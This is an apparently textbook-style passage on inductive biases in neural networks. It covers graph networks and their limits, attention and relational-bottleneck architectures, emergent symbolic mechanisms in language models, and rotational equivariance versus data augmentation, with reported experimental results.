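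The first assumption depends on having a suitable graph. Molecules and road maps come with edges, but for a photograph or a paragraph an engineer has to choose them. The simplest choice is to connect every node to every other, as attention does, but a thousand nodes then have 999,000 directed edges.

### More objects than in training

A trained graph network can run on a larger system, but its predictions there may not be accurate. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known early test in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*. They trained an early graph network, the interaction network, on three kinds of two-dimensional simulation: bodies that attract each other by gravity, balls that bounce in a box, and a string of masses and springs that falls onto a solid object. For each kind, the network learned from a million examples to predict velocities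 one step ahead.

On new scenes with six bodies, the number used in training, the interaction network had a mean squared error of 0.25. A fully connected network had an error of 79, hardly better than the 82 from assuming constant velocity. Without its edge function, the interaction network had an error of 76, so its advantage came from modelling the interactions.

They then changed the number of objects. The last column below gives the error of networks trained on six bodies, six balls or a string of 15 masses, and the column before it gives the error of networks trained on the same number of objects they were tested on.

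| Test system | Constant velocity | Trained on the test size | Trained on the original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 |
| String of 30 masses | 0.010 | 0.00066 | 0.00074 |

The error was about 30 times as high with 12 bodies as with six, but most of the increase is because the problem is harder, since even a network trained on 12 bodies had an error of 5.2. The network trained on six bodies did better on three-body scenes than the one trained on three, probably because a six-body scene contains 30 ordered pairs to learn from and a three-body scene only six.

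These errors are for a single step. Over a thousand steps the simulated motion usually looked realistic, but it could end up far from the true motion, because small errors grow quickly in such systems.

Later simulators handle solid objects in three dimensions. Many describe each surface as a mesh of small triangles and pass messages between the triangles' corners. *RigidFormer* (2026) introduced a model that needs no mesh. It summarises each object in one vector and uses attention between objects. On MOVi-B, a benchmark of simulated collisions, its average position error after 100 frames was 0.108 metres, compared with 0.176 for HopNet, a mesh-based graph network. It ran at 83.6 frames per second, compared with 0.2 for HopNet.

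*RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) returns to local connections between objects. Its simulator links each surface point to a few nearby points on other objects, then uses attention to combine the effects within each object. It finds these neighbours again at every step, so links appear and disappear as objects meet and part. Battaglia and colleagues listed this kind of changing graph as an open problem in 2018. After 100 frames on MOVi-B, RiCo's errors were 0.111 metres in position and 9.5 degrees in rotation, while *RigidFormer* reports 0.108 metres and 12.7 degrees. Ouyang and colleagues claim a clear lead in position too, but the RigidFormer errors they quote are higher than those *RigidFormer* reports.

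RiCo was also trained on scenes of 3 to 10 objects and tested on three scenes of 270. After 120 steps, the position error was between 0.017 and 0.029 metres. By step 360 it had grown to between 0.71 and 0.84 metres, and the orientation error was 78 to 90 degrees. Most of the collisions in these scenes happened late, so the low early errors are weak evidence that the learned contact rules carry over to scenes with many objects.

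### Graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

Six identical nodes can be connected in a single ring or in two separate rings of three. If the nodes are carbon atoms and the hydrogen is left out, the first graph represents cyclohexane and the second represents two cyclopropane molecules.

Suppose every node starts with the value 1, and each step adds the values of its neighbours to its own. In both graphs every node has two neighbours, so its value becomes 3 after one step and 9 after two, and the totals over the six nodes are 18 and then 54. A different update function wouldn't help, because all the nodes start alike and receive the same two messages, so they remain alike. The global attributes don't help either, because they depend on the same totals. So no amount of training data can teach a message-passing network to tell the two graphs apart.

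The general limit comes from a procedure that Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968. It gives all nodes the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two graphs end up with different colour counts, the graphs are different. If the counts always agree, as they do for the rings, the graphs may still differ, but ordinary message passing cannot tell them apart.

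One way around the limit is to give every node a unique label or a random number. A network can then detect that a path of three edges has returned to its starting point. However, arbitrary labels partly bring back the problem of the planets, because the network has to learn from examples that the labelling makes no difference. Real attributes work better where they exist. The balls on the track have different positions and masses, so their nodes already differ.

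### Information from far away

If an answer depends on a node ten edges away, message passing needs at least ten rounds to carry that node's information, and by then information from many other nodes has arrived too. In a graph without loops where every node has three neighbours, 3,070 nodes lie within ten edges of any given node (including the node itself). If each node stores 64 numbers, everything relevant about all 3,070 nodes has to be compressed into those 64. Researchers call this problem over-squashing.

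Distant information can also fade, as it does in a recurrent network. Suppose the nodes form a long chain, and each step replaces every node's value with the average of that value and its two neighbours' values. After ten steps, the initial value of a node ten edges away has a weight of only 1/59,049 in the result. A trained network can weight its messages differently, but it has to use the same rule for all of them, including the irrelevant ones.

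More rounds of message passing let information travel further across the graph, but each node then has to compress information from more nodes into a fixed-size vector. Global attributes let any two nodes exchange information without passing it along the edges between them, but all of this information has to fit into one vector. Alon and Yahav (2021) connected every node to every other in the network's last layer, which helps information move between distant nodes but adds many edges.

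*RigidFormer* represents each solid object as a single unit. One reason it gives is that a blow to one corner of a box moves the whole box at once, while in a mesh the effect has to travel from corner to corner along the edges.

### Edges that carry no information

A graph can also do harm when its edges have nothing to do with the answer. A molecule's mass, for example, depends on its atoms and not on the bonds between them. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, asked whether graph networks learn to ignore the edges in such cases. They studied layers of the form

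$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \sigma\Big(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{W}_2\sum_{j \in \delta(i)} \mathbf{h}_j + \mathbf{b}\Big),$$

where σ is the activation function. Such a layer can ignore the graph completely by setting $\mathbf{W}_2$ to zero.

In their main experiment, each graph had 20 nodes with 128 random features per node. The label depended only on the sum of the features, and each pair of nodes was connected with probability 0.5. The network classified 94.5% of new graphs correctly. When they removed all the edges and trained the same architecture again, it reached 97.5%. The first network could have represented the better solution, but training didn't find it. In a further experiment, they kept the features and changed only the type of graph, and accuracy changed too. For every type of graph that had edges, the weights on the neighbours were larger overall than the weights on the node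 itself.

Their explanation starts from graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, r. Adding up the neighbour sums over all nodes counts each node r times, so the total that $\mathbf{W}_2$ multiplies is r times the total that $\mathbf{W}_1$ multiplies. In the simplified linear networks they analyse, gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For example, suppose that r = 5, the weights are single numbers, and $w_1 + 5w_2$ has to equal 26. Setting $w_2$ to zero requires $w_1 = 26$, which gives a sum of squares of 26² = 676. Setting $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 5$ gives 1 + 25 = 26. Training therefore tends to use the edges, and in general ends with $w_2 = r w_1$.

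This is harmless when all nodes have the same number of neighbours. On other graphs, the learned rule gives a node with d neighbours a weight proportional to 1 + 5d. In a star of 20 nodes, where one central node connects to all the others, the centre gets a weight of 96 and each outer node a weight of 6, although the correct rule weights them equally. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a network on graphs with five neighbours per node, it scored 100% on graphs with 10 or 15 neighbours per node and on random graphs, but 75.9% on stars. They also proved that for some pairs of training and test graphs, the error stays at 25% or more even with unlimited training examples.

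They then compared four graph networks with an edge-free Deep Sets model on real data. They also tried adding edges between nodes with few neighbours to make neighbour counts more even, and marked the added edges so the networks could distinguish them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the range over the four graph networks.

| Dataset | Without edges | Original edges | With added edges |
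|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes (six classes of enzyme) | 64.2 | 58.2–60.9 | 59.7–64.0 |
| D&D (enzyme or not) | 77.5 | 70.6–74.5 | 73.9–77.1 |
| Proteins (enzyme or not) | 74.1 | 72.2–73.9 | 74.8–76.7 |
| NCI1 (effect on tumour growth) | 72.8 | 76.5–80.5 | 80.0–83.1 |
| Reddit-B (type of online community) | 80.9 | 83.2–90.6 | 87.0–92.3 |

On the first two datasets, the model without edges beat all four graph networks, even when those networks used the added edges. The differences on Proteins are about as large as the variation between runs. On NCI1 and Reddit-B, using edges clearly helped. The added edges improved every graph network on every dataset, but these gains don't prove that uneven numbers of neighbours had hurt performance, since extra edges also shorten the paths between distant nodes.

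Gomes and colleagues, in *When Are Graph Neural Networks Better than Structure-Agnostic Methods?*, found a similar pattern in two-layer networks, where a plain fully connected network can often do better if the graph's structure doesn't match the graph network's assumptions. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) credits graph networks with advances in drug discovery and weather forecasting, but describes them as sometimes "an elaborate way to match what a strong baseline already does".

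The choice of test data complicates such comparisons. *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025) argues that many benchmark datasets represent the underlying data poorly, so a graph network's failure on one of them may be due to a badly chosen graph. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always training a model without edges as well, which is an easy way to check whether the graph helps on a given task.

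## Attention and networks that reason from comparisons

A message-passing network needs a graph, and many inputs don't come with one. In a sentence, for example, a verb may depend on the word next to it or on a word twenty places away. Attention connects every element to every other and uses their contents to compute how much weight to give each connection. It is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

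### How attention works

Three learned matrices turn each element's vector into a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. Attention scores element j for element i by multiplying the matching entries of i's query and j's key and adding up the products (the inner product). It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j)}{\sum_l \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_l)}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

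The softmax function turns the scores into weights. Most implementations first divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension, so that vectors with more entries don't produce larger scores.

Take the words "dog bites man", and suppose that the query of "bites" is (2, 0).

| Word | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
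| bites | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 4) |
| man | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The new vector for "bites" is 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (3.15, 0.85), which comes mostly from "dog". The other two words have their own queries and therefore their own weights. A transformer layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and then applies a small fully connected network to each element separately.

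Attention uses the same matrices for every pair of elements, so their size doesn't depend on the length of the text. But the number of scores grows with the square of the length.

Attention by itself also ignores order. In "man bites dog", the word "bites" gets the same vector as before, (3.15, 0.85), so the vector doesn't indicate who bit whom. Engineers therefore add information about positions. Most language models also block attention to later words, which provides some information about order.

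These assumptions are weaker than those of a convolution or a graph network, because the network has to learn from data which relations matter.

### One function for every pair

An older design also considers all pairs but keeps more information about each. The Relation Network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, introduced, computes

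$$y = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j)\Big),$$

where the $o_i$ are objects and f and g are small fully connected networks. Like the interaction network of the previous year, it reuses one function for all pairs, but it needs no list of which objects interact.

Santoro and colleagues tested the Relation Network on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions such as whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. A convolutional network reduced each image to a grid of cells, and the Relation Network treated every cell as an object, whether it contained a cube, part of a cube or only background. A recurrent network encoded the question, and g took this encoding as input along with each pair of cells. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

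| Method | All questions | Naming an attribute | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the type of question | 41.8 | 36.0 | 51.3 |
| Best earlier network | 68.5 | 85.3 | 52.3 |
| Same design, retrained by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Relation Network | 95.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| People | 92.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 |

The best earlier network was good at naming attributes but hardly better than chance when comparing them. Better training raised the same design's score on comparisons by 23 points, and the Relation Network added another 22.

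### Letting only the comparisons through

Because the function g receives both objects in full, it can learn that two red cubes match and two blue spheres match without learning what matching is. It may then fail on two green cones. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) describes a stricter constraint, a relational bottleneck, which passes on the relations between objects, such as "same" or "different", and discards information about the individual objects.

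A standard test uses the patterns ABA and ABB, which seven-month-old infants can recognise in words they have never heard. Suppose a network trains on two symbols, sun = (1, 0, 0, 0) and moon = (0, 1, 0, 0), and then has to classify sequences of cup = (0, 0, 1, 0) and fork = (0, 0, 0, 1). Taking the inner product of every pair in a sequence gives a similarity matrix:

$$R_{ABA} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{ABB} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

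The sequences sun–moon–sun and cup–fork–cup have the same matrix of pairwise similarities, so a network that receives only this matrix must give both the same answer, whatever its weights. To distinguish ABA from ABB, the network can subtract the similarity of the second and third symbols from that of the first and third, which gives +1 for ABA and −1 for ABB.

A fully connected network that takes the twelve raw numbers as input has no such guarantee. The inputs for cup and fork are zero throughout training, so gradient descent never changes the weights attached to them. When a cup first appears, those weights still have their random starting values.

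The guarantee is weaker for real inputs, because different objects can look alike. If fork were (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), its similarity to cup would be 0.6, and the rule would give 0.4 for cup–fork–cup instead of 1. The answer is still right, but by a smaller margin. Networks usually also learn the vectors, and an encoder trained on few symbols may give two new ones nearly the same vector.

In 2022, Kerg and colleagues built almost exactly this network and called it CoRelNet. It computes the similarity matrix, applies a softmax and passes the result to a fully connected network. It simplified the previous year's ESBN, a recurrent network with an external memory that applied abstract rules to new objects almost perfectly. According to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), CoRelNet showed that a similarity matrix is enough to support out-of-distribution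 generalisation.

### Symbols in place of contents

A bottleneck can also be built into attention. In ordinary attention the comparison produces only a weight, and the next layer receives a blend of the elements' contents. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, argue that this mixture makes relations expensive to learn. Their module, the Abstractor, replaces the values with vectors they call symbols, which identify an element without describing it:

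$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{s}_j.$$

In the simplest version, $\mathbf{s}_j$ depends only on the position j. If the symbols for the three positions in "dog bites man" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the output for "bites" is (0.665, 0.090, 0.245). The only information later layers receive about the words is how well "bites" matched each position.

An Abstractor can make several kinds of comparison at once, and experiments by Altabaa and colleagues suggest why one kind isn't always enough. They gave 64 random vectors an arbitrary ranking, trained networks on up to half of the 4,096 ordered pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. A fully connected network and CoRelNet both failed completely. Altabaa and colleagues attribute CoRelNet's failure to its symmetric measure of similarity, which is the same for x and y in either order and so doesn't indicate which comes first.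 A variant that encoded the two objects with different matrices learned the ranking, as did the Abstractor. Every object could appear in training, so the experiment tested generalisation to new pairs but not to new objects.

The other experiment used the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each of four attributes (colour, number, pattern and shape) is either the same on all three or different on all three. CoRelNet computes only one similarity for each pair of cards, which has to cover all four attributes. Its accuracy stayed at chance (50%) at every training set size, and removing its softmax helped only a little. The Abstractor made four comparisons per pair and clearly outperformed CoRelNet.

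Some problems also need comparisons between comparisons, such as whether two rows of objects follow the same pattern. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) notes that CoRelNet is limited to pairs, and proposes layers that compare whole groups of relations. Stacking Abstractors can also build higher-order relations.

The cleanest evidence on sample complexity comes from a sorting task. Altabaa and colleagues combined 4 values of one attribute with 12 of another to make 48 objects, ranked by the first attribute and then by the second. Each network received ten objects in random order and had to list their positions in sorted order. The training sets ranged from 100 to 3,000 sequences. The Abstractor model needed far fewer sequences than a transformer with somewhat more parameters, and far fewer than a copy of itself that used ordinary attention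 instead of relational attention. The copy had the same number of parameters, so the advantage came from withholding the objects' contents from the output of attention.

Training first on a related task, with the values of the first attribute ranked differently, made the Abstractor learn the original task much faster but didn't help the transformer. Altabaa and colleagues also multiplied the objects by a random matrix after training, which gave every object an unfamiliar vector. The Abstractor's accuracy fell less than the transformer's. One reason they offer is that such a matrix roughly preserves inner products in high dimensions, although each vector here had only 12 numbers.

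### When the answer needs the contents too

The sequences sun–moon–sun and cup–fork–cup have the same similarity matrix, so later layers cannot use it to determine whether the first object was a sun or a cup. This doesn't matter if the task is to decide whether the pattern is ABA. But if the task is to continue cup–fork with the right object, the matrix can at most indicate a position in the sequence, and another mechanism has to retrieve the cup.

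Altabaa and colleagues call the first kind of task purely relational and the second partially relational. Expanding (2x + 3)(x − 1) is partially relational, because the answer depends on the actual digits. For such tasks, they connected the part of the network that produces the answer to both an Abstractor and an ordinary encoder. On five types of maths problem, this hybrid beat a transformer of about the same size.

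Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, mix the two within each layer. Some heads of their dual attention transformer are ordinary. The others compute

$$\mathbf{x}_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{W}_r\,\mathbf{r}_{ij} + \mathbf{W}_s\,\mathbf{s}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ is a list of comparisons between elements i and j, and $\mathbf{s}_j$ is again a symbol. The separate list means that the scores used to select an element no longer have to describe the relation as well.

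On visual puzzles that depend only on which objects are the same, a network with only relational heads learned slightly faster than one with both relational and ordinary heads. CoRelNet, which Altabaa and Lafferty say was designed partly for these puzzles, did slightly better still. The strictest bias therefore worked best where its assumption held exactly, but keeping ordinary heads made the mixed network only slightly worse.

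The four-layer mixed network got 91.4% of characters correct when expanding polynomials, compared with 89.2% for a larger transformer of the same depth. On linear equations, the scores were 73.1% and 53.2%. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of the mixed design, since the transformer scored 64.0% with only two layers and seems to have trained poorly at greater depth. The mixed design also helped with small photographs, scoring 89.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with 86.4% for an ordinary transformer.

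The gains in language have been smaller. In the original experiments, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 16.94 to 16.09 in models with about 350 million parameters and by less in larger ones. Brasoveanu and colleagues describe this evidence as modest. They trained their own models on only 10 million words and tested them on BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The best dual attention model scored 70.66% and the best standard transformer 68.16%. The two also differed in activation function and starting weights, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

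Average grammar scores peaked when 6 of the 12 heads were relational, and tended to fall as the relational share grew. The total was fixed, so each added relational head replaced an ordinary one. This pattern is what one would expect if language is partially relational.

### Symbolic mechanisms without the constraint

Large language models can follow abstract rules even though nothing in their architecture forces them to discard the specific content of their inputs. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an openly available model, two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by an incomplete third. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

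They then traced how it did so. Take the examples kite–lamp–kite and moss–drum–moss, followed by cup–fork. Three groups of heads work one after another:

1. Symbol abstraction heads in the early layers connect the second "kite" to the first. They pass on mainly the position of the match, which marks the token as an A.
2. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers use the roles in the two examples to predict that the next token is an A.
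3. Retrieval heads in the later layers find the token that fills role A in the third sequence, "cup".

The symbol abstraction heads do roughly what an Abstractor is designed to do, and the retrieval heads recover the contents that a strict bottleneck would lose.

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues copied activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles, and measured how much the answer shifted. Disabling the top-ranked heads in any group quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling low-ranked heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left. The heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

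Attention already compares elements by inner products and separates keys from values, so Yang and colleagues left open whether these features had helped the mechanism to develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They computed the average difference between a network's activations under the two rules, added it to the activations for a prompt that followed one rule, and counted how often the network switched to the answer required by the other. A high rate of switching, which they call the flip rate, means that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens and uses it. In transformers, it depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

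| What varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 0% with 50 | near 100% with 500 or more |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Tokens that only ever fill one role | near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

If every token always fills the same role, a network trained on a small vocabulary can memorise the roles without comparing tokens. Transformers trained this way on 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles, while those trained on a larger vocabulary still succeeded. Some networks with small vocabularies eventually found the symbolic solution too, long after they had reached high accuracy by other means.

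Changing the architecture made much less difference. Li and Webb replaced the inner products with a small learned network, used one matrix for queries, keys and values, and gave each position its own weights outside the attention operation. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or more in each case. A fully connected network without attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps of 24 examples each to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 steps for the transformer.

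Li and Webb conclude that varied data causes these mechanisms to emerge and that architectural biases are not necessary. However, their small transformers reproduced only the symbol abstraction heads and applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B. The fully connected network also had some relational bias. Like the transformers, it looked up each token in a single table of vectors shared by all positions, so a repeated token contributed the same vector wherever it appeared. The fully connected network in the sun-and-moon example has separate weights for each position and no shared table.

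## Building in symmetry, and teaching it by data augmentation

A convolutional layer builds in symmetry under shifts in space, and a graph network builds in symmetry under reordering of its nodes. Many tasks have other symmetries, such as rotation in pictures of galaxies. Engineers can build these into the network or try to teach them by data augmentation. Quarter turns are the easiest case to follow because they move every pixel of a square image exactly onto a pixel position.

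### Averaging and weight tying

Any network f becomes invariant under quarter turns if it processes all four versions of the image and averages the results:

$$\bar f(x) = \tfrac14\left[f(x) + f(gx) + f(g^2x) + f(g^3x)\right],$$

where g is a quarter turn. Turning the image only changes the order of the four terms, so the average stays the same.

For example, a two-by-two-pixel image might have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, read clockwise from the top left, and f might multiply them by the weights 5, 0, 0 and 1 and add up the products. The four rotations of the image give 9, 23, 17 and 11, which average 15. A single weight of 1.5 for every pixel gives the same answer, since 1.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 15, so averaging replaces four free weights with one.

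If the output is an image, each output has to be turned back before averaging, which makes the network equivariant. Group averaging has the drawback of extra computation, with quarter turns needing four passes through the network. For a continuous group such as all rotations, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) point out in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* that only an approximate average over a finite selection is possible.

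Weight tying achieves equivariance in one pass. The first layer applies each filter in four orientations, which gives four feature maps. If the original filter responds to edges that are dark on the left and light on the right, the rotated copies respond to the same kind of edge in the other three directions. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each map by the same amount and moves it to the next orientation in the cycle.

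Later layers have to preserve this cycle. In the network that Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) describe in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, the step that mixes orientations is

$$y_r = \sum_{s=0}^{3} W_{(s-r)\bmod 4}\; x_s,$$

where r and s number the orientations from 0 to 3, and "mod 4" means that the count starts again at 0 after 3. The weight depends only on the difference between two orientations, just as a convolution's weight depends only on the offset between two pixels. Connecting four inputs to four outputs normally takes 16 weights, but here it takes four. With the weights (1, 2, 0, 0), the input (5, 0, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 2, 11). Moving the input one place along the cycle, to (1, 5, 0, 0), gives (11, 5, 0, 2), which is the old output moved one place along. To make the final answer invariant, the network can average over the four orientations at the end.

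### How much data a symmetry saves

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split any function f into its average $\bar f$ over the symmetry's transformations and a remainder $f - \bar f$. They proved that if the true answer is invariant and the symmetry leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the remainder. This holds however f was trained. It also supports test-time augmentation, the common practice of averaging a network's predictions over several randomly transformed copies of an input.

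The size of the remainder depends on the learner. For linear regression with d features, n examples and noise of variance σ², Elesedy and Zaidi found that averaging lowers the expected error by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1} \qquad \text{if } n > d+1,$$

where dim A is the number of free coefficients that the symmetry removes.

Suppose there are 10 features and the target doesn't depend on their order. All 10 coefficients must then be equal, which leaves 1 free coefficient and makes dim A equal to 9. Averaging reduces the error by 9σ²/(n − 11), which is σ² with 20 examples and 0.1σ² with 101. By the same calculation, the ordinary fit has an extra error of 10σ²/(n − 11) beyond the unavoidable noise, so averaging removes nine tenths of it. With 20 examples, the extra error is 1.11σ² for the ordinary fit, 0.11σ² after averaging and 0.06σ² when a single shared coefficient is fitted from the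 start.

When there are fewer examples than features, the symmetry helps even without noise, because the data don't determine all the coefficients. With five examples in the same problem, averaging removes error equal to about 21% of the target's variance.

These formulas assume a linear, exactly invariant target and Gaussian inputs whose features are independent and have equal variance. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, Elesedy (2021) proved that invariance also strictly improves generalisation in kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved functions by comparing each new input with the training examples. This result still requires the target to be exactly invariant and the symmetry to leave the distribution of inputs unchanged.

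Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, worked out how large the benefit is. With an invariant kernel, the error shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2 V}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

Here, s measures how smooth the target is. V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging all inputs that the symmetry maps to one another.

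A finite group divides the volume by the number of its transformations, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by that number. With quarter turns, 1,000 images have the effect of 4,000. For sets of ten elements, the multiplier is 10!, or 3,628,800. The gain is far larger than in the linear example because a linear model has only ten coefficients to learn, while kernel regression could fit a different answer to every ordering.

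A continuous group has infinitely many transformations, and invariance to it mainly lowers the dimension. Describing the positions of three atoms requires nine numbers, but if the answer doesn't depend on where the molecule is or which way it faces, the three distances between the atoms are enough. The dimension d then falls from 9 to 3. If s is 9, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.86, and cutting the error to a tenth takes about 15 times as many examples instead of 32.

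Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They assume that the target is smooth and exactly invariant, and that the inputs lie on a compact manifold (a bounded, smooth space, such as the surface of a sphere). They compare against kernel regression with no built-in symmetry. Some very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression, but an ordinary network may learn part of a symmetry from its data, so building it in may save less.

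### Teaching a symmetry through data

Augmentation works with any architecture and needs no special layers. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that equivariant layers often run more slowly on standard hardware and can be hard to train.

However, augmentation teaches a symmetry only approximately. A network trained on rotated photographs of cats may give nearly the same answer however a new cat photograph is rotated, but it isn't guaranteed to do the same for an X-ray. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain that a built-in symmetry holds exactly, even for inputs unlike any in the training data.

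Networks can also become more equivariant through ordinary training. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured equivariance in hundreds of trained image classifiers by calculating how fast a network's output departs from perfect equivariance as the image starts to shift or turn. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, were often more equivariant under shifts than convolutional networks. These are correlations, so they don't prove that equivariance made the networks more accurate.

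Convolutional networks did worse than one might expect partly because of aliasing. Activation functions and downsampling can leave patterns too fine for the pixel grid, which then appear as coarser ones. For example, seven stripes sampled by a row of ten pixels appear as three, and when the real stripes move slightly right, the apparent ones move left. The network is therefore not equivariant under shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

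Later results suggest that fixing this problem does little for ordinary accuracy. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, compared a small vision transformer with a version redesigned to avoid aliasing and ignore absolute position. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the original classified 70.5% of images correctly, but only 68.8% after random shifts in which pixels leaving one side re-entered on the other. The redesigned network classified 70.6% correctly in both cases.

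### Quarter turns in image classification

Hölzl and colleagues tested when built-in rotation symmetry helps with ordinary photographs and medical images. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version that is equivariant under quarter turns. Both produce the same number of features, but weight tying reduced the equivariant version's parameters from 50.3 million to 8.4 million. They trained each network from scratch three times on nine datasets, which ranged from 3,300 to 262,000 training images.

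The equivariant network had two variants. One passed the features for all four orientations to the final classifier separately, while the other first combined them into an invariant summary. Hölzl and colleagues also trained the ordinary network with random quarter turns. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the datasets, from smallest to largest, and the average over all nine.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, augmented | Equivariant, invariant summary | Equivariant, orientations kept |
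|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 56.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 29.1 | 16.0 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 68.1 | 60.8 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| PCam (tissue slides) | 83.2 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Average of all nine | 57.3 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 |

The equivariant network that kept the orientations beat the ordinary one on every dataset, by 10.26 percentage points on average. Its lead shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. This break-even point is only a rough guide because it lies just beyond the largest dataset, and the nine datasets also differ in subject and number of classes. A similar comparison between two transformers gave an average lead of 10.54 points, but the decline with more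 data was weaker and not statistically significant.

When both networks were trained first on ImageNet and then on each dataset, the ordinary one scored 2.84 points higher on average. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that pre-training can replace built-in symmetry. But the ordinary network also had six times as many parameters, which may have helped it learn from the larger dataset.

Building in rotational symmetry helped most with aircraft photographs (a gain of 27.87 points), even though these have a clear natural orientation. Orientation was measured by training a classifier to tell the original images from randomly rotated ones, so a score of 50% would mean there was no detectable orientation. The classifier scored 87.6% on the aircraft photographs, about the highest possible, and 50.2% on the tissue slides, where the symmetry gave a gain of only 1.85 points. One likely reason the symmetry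 helped with the aircraft is that edges and corners point in every direction even when the aircraft are upright, so sharing filters across orientations still saves data. The tissue slides were also the largest dataset, and that alone could explain their small gain.

The best network used orientation. When Hölzl and colleagues replaced the final classifier's separate weights for the four orientations with their average, accuracy fell by 9.19 points. Only 69% of this network's predictions stayed the same after a quarter turn, so they were not invariant, although its features were equivariant. On scenes, the network with the invariant summary did worse than the ordinary one, perhaps because it helps to know that the sky is usually at the top.

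Augmentation lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.71 points on average. About three quarters of the network's training went to rotated copies, but most of the test photographs were upright, so it trained largely on orientations that rarely appeared in the test. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks with arbitrary orientations. On the tissue slides, augmentation made almost no difference.

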